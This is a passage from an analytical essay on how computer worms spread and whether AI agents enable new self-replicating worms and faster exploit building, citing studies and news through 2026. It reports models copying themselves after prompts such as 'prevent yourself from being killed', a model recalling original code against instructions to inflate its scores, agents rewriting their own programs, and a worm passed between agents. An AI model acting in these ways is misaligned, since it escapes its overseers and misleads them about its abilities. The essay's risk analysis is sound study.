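- The infection rate, β, is the number of other machines that one infected machine infects per week while nearly all the others are clean.
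- The removal rate, δ, is the share of infected machines that people clean each week.

If i is the share of all machines that carry the virus, then

di/dt = β·i·(1 − i) − δ·i

The first term counts new infections. It includes (1 − i) because only uninfected machines can be newly infected. The second term counts the machines that people clean. At the start i is tiny, so (1 − i) is almost 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt = (β − δ)·i. If β is below δ, the virus dies out. If β is above δ, the virus spreads until new infections and clean-ups balance, which happens when β(1 − i) = δ, or i = 1 − δ/β.

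Suppose (all these numbers are invented) that people clean a fifth of infected machines each week, so δ is 0.2. If a virus with a β of 0.1 starts on 1,000 machines, the number infected falls by about a tenth each week, and after a year five or six machines still have it. A second virus, with a β of 0.4, levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.4, or half of all machines. At that point half of its attempts to spread reach machines that already have it, so it infects new machines only as fast as people clean old ones.

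Small differences matter most near the threshold. With the same δ, a virus with a β of 0.19 disappears, while one with a β of 0.21 settles at nearly 5% of all machines, or almost 5 million out of 100 million PCs. A virus writer had no good way to know which side of the threshold his virus would fall on. It could work perfectly on his own computer and still fail to spread because people in his town rarely swapped disks, or because a scanner recognised it. This helps explain why so few known viruses spread in the wild.

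The model assumes that every machine is equally likely to infect every other, which was never true of people swapping disks. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) extends the threshold to any pattern of connections and to a wide range of rules for spreading. The threshold depends on the network's largest eigenvalue, a number that is higher when machines have more contacts. Each new contact between computers therefore makes it easier for a virus to survive, even if its author is no more skilled than before.

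### What carried the first big worms

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm in November 1988. It spread by exploiting flaws in widely installed network programs, guessing passwords, and using each computer's list of trusted machines. By the usual estimate, it infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. It could spread this far because universities and laboratories ran much the same software and left their computers open to one another.

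Melissa and ILOVEYOU needed people to open them. Melissa, in 1999, was a Word document that mailed itself to the first 50 addresses in the victim's Outlook address book. If we ignore people who received it twice, it kept growing as long as more than one recipient in 50 opened it on a computer with Word and Outlook. ILOVEYOU, a year later, posed as a love letter and mailed itself to everyone in the address book. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop point out in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (2002) that address books form a network. The worms spread along this network, so the message usually came from someone the victim knew. Mail systems at the time rarely blocked attachments that could run as programs.

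Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that ILOVEYOU took one person two weeks to write. If the figure of 50 million machines is right, it reached five million machines for each working day spent writing it. Nobody had to choose the victims or do anything more after the release.

### How fast a network worm grows

In July 2001, Code Red spread without any action by users. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and tried internet addresses at random until it found another server with the same flaw. On the night after the outbreak, the security researcher Stuart Staniford posted an equation for its growth to a mailing list, which he called "late night, hasty math" in *Code-Red* (Staniford, 2001). The equation held up well, and *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) presents it in full.

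Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and a the share of them that the worm has infected. At the start, each infected machine finds and infects K others per hour. Later, a share a of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only K(1 − a). There are N·a infected machines, so in a short time dt the number of new infections is N·da = N·a·K(1 − a)·dt. Dividing by N and dt gives

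da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

This is Kephart and White's equation without the removal term, which Staniford and colleagues left out because a worm like this finishes spreading long before most owners can repair their machines. Early on, (1 − a) is nearly 1, so da/dt ≈ K·a and the infected share grows as e^(Kt). The share doubles when e^(Kt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K.

| Outbreak | K | Doubling time |
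|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes |
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 59 minutes |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | 4.9 per minute | 8.5 seconds |

K for Code Red comes from fitting the equation to the number of probes that one organisation received each hour, and K for Slammer is calculated from the measured doubling time. The figures are less exact than they look. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which disagrees with the 2002 paper even though the three people who wrote that paper worked on both. It also gives an infection rate of about seven machines a minute for each copy of Slammer, which would imply a doubling time of six seconds.

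Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address before it could go further, but Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single message that needed no reply. Each copy could therefore send messages as fast as its internet connection allowed, which was about 4,000 a second on average. Slammer reached 90% of the vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. The number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate that would have taken it from one machine to 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down. Administrators began to block it within the hour, after it had infected almost every machine it could.

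K also depends on how many machines share the flaw. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a randomly chosen address belonged to one of Slammer's 75,000 victims about once in 57,000 tries. At 4,000 tries a second, each copy found 0.07 victims a second, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. If only a tenth as many machines had run the vulnerable software, the doubling time would have been ten times as long. Code Red slowed down in August for the same reason. Its program had not changed, but Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to less than 40% of its earlier level.

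Slower worms reached the most machines. Slammer could infect only computers with the flaw it exploited, and Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines, with perhaps considerably more that they could not see. In Halstead and Righetti's table, the mail worms Klez and SirCam reached about 7 million and 2.3 million machines. They spread much more slowly than Slammer, but nearly everyone with a PC had e-mail.

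### Authors who misjudged their own programs

Morris said he had meant his worm to spread slowly and unnoticed. Each copy checked whether a machine was already infected, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer, so one time in seven the worm installed itself regardless. This happened far too often, and copies piled up until the machines stopped working. People noticed within hours. David Smith told the court that he had expected Melissa to do only minor damage.

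By contrast, the first version of Code Red, which appeared on 13 July 2001, spread slowly because of a fault in how it picked addresses. Every copy worked through the same lists in the same order, so new copies mostly retried machines that earlier ones had tried. The number of infections grew linearly and stayed small. Six days later somebody released a nearly identical program with the fault corrected, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. This version was supposed to stop spreading at midnight, but it stayed active on computers with wrong clocks until 1 August, when it started spreading again.

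Slammer also had errors in the code that chose addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. The errors hardly mattered, because the copies started from different points and covered each other's gaps. The worm carried no malicious payload, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

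States made similar mistakes. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and much of NotPetya's damage may have fallen on companies its makers didn't mean to hit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that modest changes to either program could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. An author's intentions are a poor guide to the harm a self-copying program will do, because the harm depends on β, δ and K, which the author can't measure before releasing it.

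### Break-ins that cost effort each time

A person who uses an AI model to break into networks usually has neither this reach nor this uncertainty. The attacker in the OALABS case needed about 70 sessions with AI agents for each of the 14 or so companies he broke into. The attackers in the FortiGate case got into 600 firewalls in just over five weeks, but Slammer infected more than 100 times as many machines in ten minutes.

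Such an attacker has to pick targets, or at least tell an agent how to find them, and someone has to pay for the computing. If each break-in costs $5 (an invented figure), then 14 break-ins cost $70, 75,000 cost $375,000, and 50 million cost $250 million. These costs would stop almost any amateur long before he reached the scale of ILOVEYOU, whose author paid nothing for each extra victim. Harm from this kind of misuse therefore grows roughly in proportion to the effort and money spent.

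Agents reduce the effort of a break-in, and an attacker who runs several at once can attack several companies at once. Cheaper models also reduce the cost, but halving the cost of a break-in only doubles the number an attacker can afford. For break-ins to grow exponentially, as a worm's infections do, each one has to help cause more.

AI could bring that about in two ways. First, a model could help someone write an ordinary worm, a small program like Slammer that needs no AI once it is loose. The difficult part is finding the flaw and building the exploit. Halstead and Righetti asked a group of security experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build exploits powerful enough for such a worm. Under that supposition, the group's median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The group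 had only 17 to 21 members in each round, and they answered before Claude Mythos Preview made the supposition much less hypothetical.

Second, the model could travel with the worm, running on the victims' computers and working out how to enter each new computer.

### AI programs that copy themselves

In 2025 no model could do every task that self-copying requires. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of seven leading models on each task separately. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but poor at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

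Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 models would copy themselves without a direct order. Eleven did so after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". This matters more for the risk of AI systems escaping human control than for misuse, because a person who wants a worm can tell the model to copy itself.

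*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether an agent could carry out the whole sequence of breaking into a server, copying a model's weights to it and getting the copy running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts in which it did not refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The hosted models could not copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts, using a single graphics processor (GPU) that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. In one demonstration, after a single prompt, it passed through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

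The servers were easy targets because the researchers had put one simple flaw in each, with no defences behind it, and the agent knew where to look. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". That is a fair description, but such a worm is still new, since Slammer could do nothing with a machine that lacked the one flaw it exploited.

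By Kephart and White's threshold, an AI worm spreads only if each copy captures, on average, more than one new machine before somebody removes it. Air and colleagues say that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite ten days as the time a typical organisation takes to notice an intruder. At the 33% success rate, a copy that tried one new machine an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts and capture about 80 machines, far above the threshold. But the worm needs machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a powerful GPU, and Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main obstacle. If each copy finds only two in its ten days, it captures 0.67 on average and the worm dies out, but if it finds four, it captures 1.3 and the worm spreads. Nobody has measured how many a copy would find on the real internet.

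In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues showed in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that most of the machines such a worm infects don't need a GPU. They built a worm around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 and released it 15 times in a sealed network of 33 machines, only five of which counted as having GPUs. Infected machines without one sent their prompts to machines that could run the model. After seven days, the worm had copied itself to 20.4 machines on average. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies kept retrying the failed attempts. Like the old worms, it ran on its victims' hardware, so each extra victim cost the attacker nothing.

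The worm was very slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because it had to query the model hundreds of times about each target. The number of infected machines also rose in a straight line at first, as it did with the faulty Code Red, so it would be wrong to calculate a doubling time and apply it to the internet. The test conditions also favored the worm, since all 33 machines had at least one known weakness and could reach each other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers also supplied the computing from a shared pool so that they could run many trials at once. When they tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a new GPU, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

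*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) described the program as learning as it spreads. The copies shared passwords and other discoveries, but the model's weights never changed. The agent sometimes rewrote its own program after a failure, so the researchers put all their containment where it could not reach. Morris misjudged what his program would do even though it stayed as he had written it, and a program that edits itself is even harder for its author to predict.

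The need for GPUs may not last. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap household devices such as Android television boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The much larger GLM-5.2 completed a simplified version of the whole task. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that self-copying programs on such devices might follow soon after.

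They expect such a program to double only every few days. At three days per doubling, it would take about two months to grow from one device to 600,000, which was Mirai's peak. A program this slow can still spread widely among machines that nobody looks after, because the threshold depends on β compared with δ, and people rarely clean a television box that still plays television. It would fail on a company network whose staff find and remove it within days. Two months would give manufacturers and internet providers time to act, which nobody had with Slammer.

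### What has gone and what has come back

In 2001, amateurs could target a very large number of nearly identical computers that accepted unsolicited connections from the internet. Those conditions have mostly disappeared. Most home computers now sit behind routers that block such connections, and new default settings keep far more of them up to date. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that writing malware took about one person-month in 2000 and ten in 2018. The two major worms of 2017 needed exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Cheap connected devices, like those that Mirai infected, are the main exception. Many internal company networks are another, because a program that gets past the outer defences can often spread freely.

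AI agents have brought back uniformity, because millions of people and companies now use the same few AI services and agent frameworks and let the agents read messages and act on them. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. The worm passed from one agent to another and succeeded in 63% of attempts across five underlying models. It resembles ILOVEYOU more than Slammer, since it relies on a recipient that trusts what arrives. But the recipient is a program that handles messages automatically, so the worm does not have to wait for a person to open an attachment.

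OpenClaw has an isolation setting that stopped the worm completely, but *AgentWorm* reports that hardly any publicly visible configurations had it switched on. The attack also worked on other frameworks, so it doesn't depend on a single bug that one patch would fix.

This was an experiment, and agents are still much less common than Outlook was in 2000. If they become as common, the small number of suppliers would help defenders as well as attackers. The provider of a hosted model could block a spreading message for all its customers at once, which no one could do for Outlook users in 2000. People whose agents run on an open-weight model would have to switch on the isolation themselves.

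## Finding flaws and using them before they are fixed

Code Red and Slammer spread without anyone's help because each carried an exploit for a flaw in widely used software. Professional researchers, not the worms' writers, had found those flaws, and Microsoft, which made the software, had published fixes before the worms appeared. The same was true of Blaster and Sasser, two other big network worms of the period.

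| Worm | Who found the flaw | Fix published | Worm released | Time from fix to worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | eEye, a security company | 18 June 2001 | 13 July 2001 | 25 days |
| Slammer | David Litchfield, a British researcher | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days |
| Blaster | Last Stage of Delirium, a Polish research group | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| Sasser | eEye | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days |

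These intervals are only a rough guide to how long an attacker needed, since nobody knows when most of the authors started work. Some also had help with the exploit. Litchfield had published sample code to demonstrate the flaw he found, and whoever wrote Slammer built on that code. Working exploit code for the Blaster flaw was online about two weeks before the worm came out. Jeffrey Parson, who went to prison for his variant of Blaster, only altered a worm that somebody else had finished.

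Robert Morris was an exception because his worm exploited flaws that had no published fix, but he was far more skilled than the people who later used kits.

So many owners had not installed the fixes that the worms still spread. Owners had had half a year to fix the flaw that Slammer used. Some did not know they were running the vulnerable software, because other programs included a copy of Microsoft's database engine. A fix also helps attackers, because an expert can compare the program before and after the change to work out where the flaw was. Publishing a fix can therefore make things worse for anyone who is slow to install it.

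### Why attackers reuse old exploits

In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) studied attacks on three flaws in internet server software, using break-ins that victims had reported to CERT, an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Break-ins became widespread after somebody had written a script that automated the attack, rather than as soon as the flaw was publicised, and they continued long after a fix was available. Three flaws are a small sample, and many victims never report a break-in. But the result is what one would expect if most attackers were script kiddies, who needed a ready-made program because they could not exploit a flaw from a description alone.

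Professional criminals have also avoided new work, according to Allodi, Massacci and Williams in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They argue that an exploit takes a lot of work to develop, so people who attack computers in bulk keep using an old one for as long as it works on enough machines. Their model predicts that these attackers will exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and adopt new ones slowly. The predictions held when they tested them against about two million attack signatures, the traces that security software uses to recognise an attack.

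A criminal has reason to switch to a new exploit only if the extra income exceeds the cost of building it. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that he can reach a million computers and earns 10 cents from each one he infects. His old exploit still works on 30% of them, and a new one would work on 50%. Switching would gain him 200,000 machines, or $20,000. He would keep the old exploit if the new one took $50,000 of an expert's time, but would switch if a model could build it for $1,000.

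Defenders have benefited from this reluctance. They can't fix everything at once, so they start with the few flaws that attackers are known to use. This approach becomes less safe if new exploits are easy to develop.

Most amateurs could not build an exploit, even with all the money they could spend, so they waited until somebody published one. If they could download a model that builds exploits, they would no longer have to wait.

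### How far open-weight models trail

How soon amateurs get such a model depends on the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag for hacking at four to seven months. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months.

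AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. The one it reports in most detail, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hosted models for hacking even when it was new.

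The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could make more than 40 such attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, so a cheap model that often fails may still be the better buy.

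No staff defended the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so these results overstate what any of the models would achieve against a well-run company. AISI regards the network comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

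CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. CAISI is the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models. An earlier and more dramatic report, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026), compared GLM-5.2's ability to work as an agent with that of two newer hosted models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But GLM-5.2 was well behind both on CAISI's main test of exploit building.

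That test, ExploitBench, covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. The scores below come from that report and from NIST's later figure for Kimi K3. CAISI tested the three hosted models with some of their safeguards switched off.

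| Model | Type | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted, restricted | 57% |

GLM-5.2's refusals did not hinder this kind of work. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used a well-known jailbreak. It then worked through ten ExploitBench tasks without refusing any. A request to build an exploit for a particular flaw looks the same whether it comes from a security researcher or a thief, so a model trained to refuse obvious malice has little basis for telling them apart.

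### Tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the model whose weights it held back for two weeks, to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. Z.ai announced that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Later that month, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two equally good models could easily differ by six through chance. Both models failed in most attempts, but an attacker needs only one working exploit.

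As a competitor, Anthropic gains if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. It also had some reason not to publish this result, which puts a free model almost level with one that Anthropic had presented as exceptional. Other testers' results broadly agree. The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

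GLM-5.3 was less impressive at attacks in which many steps in a row must succeed. The security company Irregular gave it 13 such scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that this was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 used its initial access to reach internal services, moved between machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

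Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws came from memory. The researchers had put flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled the original code, which gave it a clue or confirmed what it had already found. It sometimes did this even when told not to. Real flaws are harder to find this way, because if the published code has always contained the mistake, the model has no clean copy to remember. Tests that use familiar code may therefore overstate a model's skill, and Irregular had seen the same thing in hosted models.

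An attacker can also wait for the developer to publish a clean copy of the code, since every fix to open-source software shows what the code should have looked like.

### Turning a fix into an attack

Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes to build exploits (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The test was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker attacking users of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes changes to its source code before it ships them to users. It presents security fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out the details, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full study. An attacker first has to notice which of the many changes are security fixes.

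The researchers gave the model a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. Working alone, it then had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

The model succeeded against all six browser versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. In one case the model used a forthcoming fix to find a memory flaw, which let it read and alter the browser's memory but not reach the file. It then worked out why each attempt crashed and added stages until the page worked. For the most recent versions it also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla,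 which fixed it in the next release on 27 October.

Mozilla could therefore not have stopped these attacks just by hiding its fixes better. The model also had to find a new flaw and connect it to what the fix had revealed. But this flaw gave Mozilla a second place to block the attack, and Ament and colleagues expect that removing it will make similar exploits harder.

The $1,000 leaves out most of what Epoch spent on the Firefox work, which was more than $100,000 including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment where the model could try out its attacks. Epoch spent about as much on Google's Chrome without getting a working attack. An amateur could not afford that. But if somebody publishes a good set of tools around the model, others can use it for free, and Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh found that attacks became widespread once somebody published tools that others could use.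 The failure against Chrome may not last either, and Ament and colleagues call it weak evidence because a better prompt or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

No provider blocked any of this work, including Z.ai. The researchers described it as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do.

A simple calculation shows why speed matters more now than it did in 2003. Suppose that as owners install a fix, the number of unprotected machines halves every h days. The share still unprotected after t days is then 0.5 to the power t/h. The two rates below are invented, one for slow updates and one for mostly automatic updates.

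| When the exploit is ready | Unprotected, if the number halves every 60 days | Unprotected, if it halves every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 185 days after the fix (Slammer) | 12% | Almost none |
| 26 days after the fix (Blaster) | 74% | 8% |
| 2 days after the fix | 98% | 82% |

When people install updates slowly, an attacker who cuts the time he needs to exploit a flaw from 26 days to two gains little, because most machines are unprotected either way. If updates are installed quickly, the same change lets him reach about ten times as many machines. Automatic updates protected people partly because attackers took weeks. A model that needs only a day or two removes much of that protection, at least for flaws that it can exploit.

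With Firefox, the model had an even bigger advantage, because the fix was public before anyone could install it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week, but that may still be too slow. Keeping the source code secret would help less than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work from compiled Windows programs without the source, although Epoch has not tried this with an open-weight model.

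Browsers are also among the best-maintained software most people own. Factory equipment, old servers and cheap connected devices may go months without a fix or never get one, so attackers have never needed to be fast to reach them. For these machines, AI mainly makes it easier to build an exploit for a flaw that has been public for years.

### What the lag implies for the newest hosted models

By the end of 2026 the best hosted models had moved well beyond Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of two OpenAI models on AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models broke into it in every run they completed, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

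In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model hacked a test network in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the public version's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Someone with an open-weight model of the same ability would also be free of the safeguards, but would not have the head start and would have to deal with any defenders the target had.

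If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could match that performance between April and July 2027, counting from the date of the test. AISI measures the lag between release dates, which makes the window earlier. GPT-6 Astra was in Epoch's index by 23 October, so the window would open by late February.

This forecast has one precedent. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the same rule would have predicted an open-weight match between early August and early November. In July, AISI warned that its measurement did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump of April. GLM-5.3's weights came out about the end of August, within the predicted window, and the model very nearly repeated the jump in exploit building, coming very close to Mythos Preview on browser exploits.

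Open-weight models have a poorer record on long attacks. Kimi K3 got little more than halfway through NIST's long attack on average, and GLM-5.3 failed ten times out of 13 in Irregular's scenarios. Mythos Preview, by contrast, completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in April. The dates above rely on a lag measured on short tasks. Zero Energy is a long attack, so an open-weight model will probably take longer to solve it than those dates suggest.

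The lag also depends on the date it is measured from. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. That figure is consistent with the shorter lags because it counts back from October. GLM-5.3 scored between hosted models from March and April and came out in August, so it was four or five months behind by AISI's method, which counts from release. A lag measured from today grows by a month every month until the next open-weight model comes out, and then it drops.

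If hosted models improve faster than before, a constant five-month lag leaves open-weight models further behind in ability. On Epoch's index, the two best hosted models scored 171 in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

The forecast also depends on the decisions of a few companies. Z.ai hesitated over GLM-5.3, and it or its government could keep a stronger model private, which would lengthen the lag. A single theft of a hosted model's weights would eliminate the lag. Two open-weight models in one study and one in another are too few to establish a general rule.

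### The warnings of April and what has happened since

Many people expected serious trouble if abilities like those of Mythos Preview spread, and Lambert has collected some of their statements. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to have exploits for almost all software, and "chaos" to follow. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, made the more easily checked forecast that attacks through known but unpatched flaws would probably increase in the following months.

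Lambert treated the release of GLM-5.3 as a test of such warnings, and took the quiet weeks that followed as a sign that the warnings were exaggerated.

Lambert's test is weaker than it looks because the warnings were about a leak in April, before defenders had had their head start with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months later, after some of the most dangerous flaws had presumably been fixed. A quiet September could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as Lambert believes, or that the head start prevented much of it. Private misuse of an open-weight model is also hard to detect.

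The three warnings Lambert quotes aren't precise predictions either, because none includes a date or an amount of damage. "Disaster" could mean hospitals and power stations out of action for weeks, or a year of unusually expensive break-ins.

The flaws that became public in "Black October" included one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, which companies use to store and develop software. When Lambert reconsidered his argument on 30 October, he still thought the trouble had so far affected only people who run large digital services, but he accepted that this could change. He wrote that his word "fine" suited people who had already expected turbulence but understated it to everyone else.

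It helps to separate three things that the name "Black October" runs together.

The evidence is strongest for disclosed flaws. Lambert describes an exponential rise, and nobody in this dispute denies that people are finding far more flaws than before. But defenders may be finding many of them, and software becomes safer once its owners install the fixes. If criminals are as reluctant to do new work as Allodi, Massacci and Williams found, most of these flaws will never be used against anyone. Epoch's result is a reason to doubt that this pattern will continue.

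There is some evidence that attacks have increased. Lambert mentions a rise in reported hacks and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. But these specialists may also be busy because their clients are rushing to install fixes and check whether anyone got in first. The number of reported hacks also depends on how closely journalists are looking, and in October they were looking very closely.

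The evidence on losses is weakest. In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert points out that exchanges had suffered large thefts long before AI could help with them, and he does not link the suspected theft to any AI model.

An exploit is also only one part of a crime. In Lambert's example, Epoch's Firefox attack, the attacker still has to get people to visit his web page and then profit from the files before anyone notices. The man in the OALABS case seems to have had trouble with that last part. This is a good argument about thieves, but it is less reassuring about someone who wants to destroy data, since he could put a working exploit into a worm and would not need to earn anything.

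The security researcher Joshua Saxe disagreed with both camps. In June, he argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had held back from hosted models because the provider's logs could expose their methods and targets. A private copy of GLM-5.2 removed that risk, and he expected a black market in access to such models, and probably serious automated attacks before the end of the year. He also wrote that defenders had so far been much faster to fix the flaws AI found than attackers had been to exploit new ones.

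The logs recovered from careless attackers do not fit the first part of this claim very well, since most of those attackers used hosted models anyway. His forecast about private use is still unresolved.

The December result prompted another official warning, in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The advice is sensible, but it responds to what models can do in a test and is not evidence that attackers are doing the same.

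The dates of attacks would be better evidence. If amateurs are using models like GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws revealed by fixes, the time between a fix and the first attack should shrink from weeks to days, and it should shrink most for software whose source code is public. Investigators can measure this without knowing which model anyone used, but they would need recovered files or logs to show that the model was open-weight, and a comparison with earlier years to show that losses had also risen.

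## How crime for profit displaced the hobby

In the 1990s a virus writer could infect thousands of computers and earn nothing, because a home computer held little that he could sell. By about 2003 millions of people had permanently connected PCs, and many of them shopped and banked online. A criminal who controlled such a PC could copy its owner's bank password, or send spam from it so that mail providers blocked the owner instead of him. With thousands of PCs, he could threaten to knock a company's website offline unless it paid. Later, criminals encrypted victims' files and charged for the key.

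Money also changed the kind of malware people wanted. A worm like Slammer, which clogs the network within minutes, is useless to someone stealing from online bank accounts, who needs the victim to notice nothing and keep logging in. The prospect of profit attracted many more attackers but gave most of them a reason to avoid the conspicuous outbreaks that had made the amateurs famous.

### From paid kits to rented services

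Most virus kits were free. Zeus, the kit for stealing from online bank accounts, was sold commercially, with optional extras. *ZeuS Banking Trojan Report* (Stevens and Jackson, 2010) listed their prices as follows.

| What the buyer got | Price in March 2010 |
|---|---|
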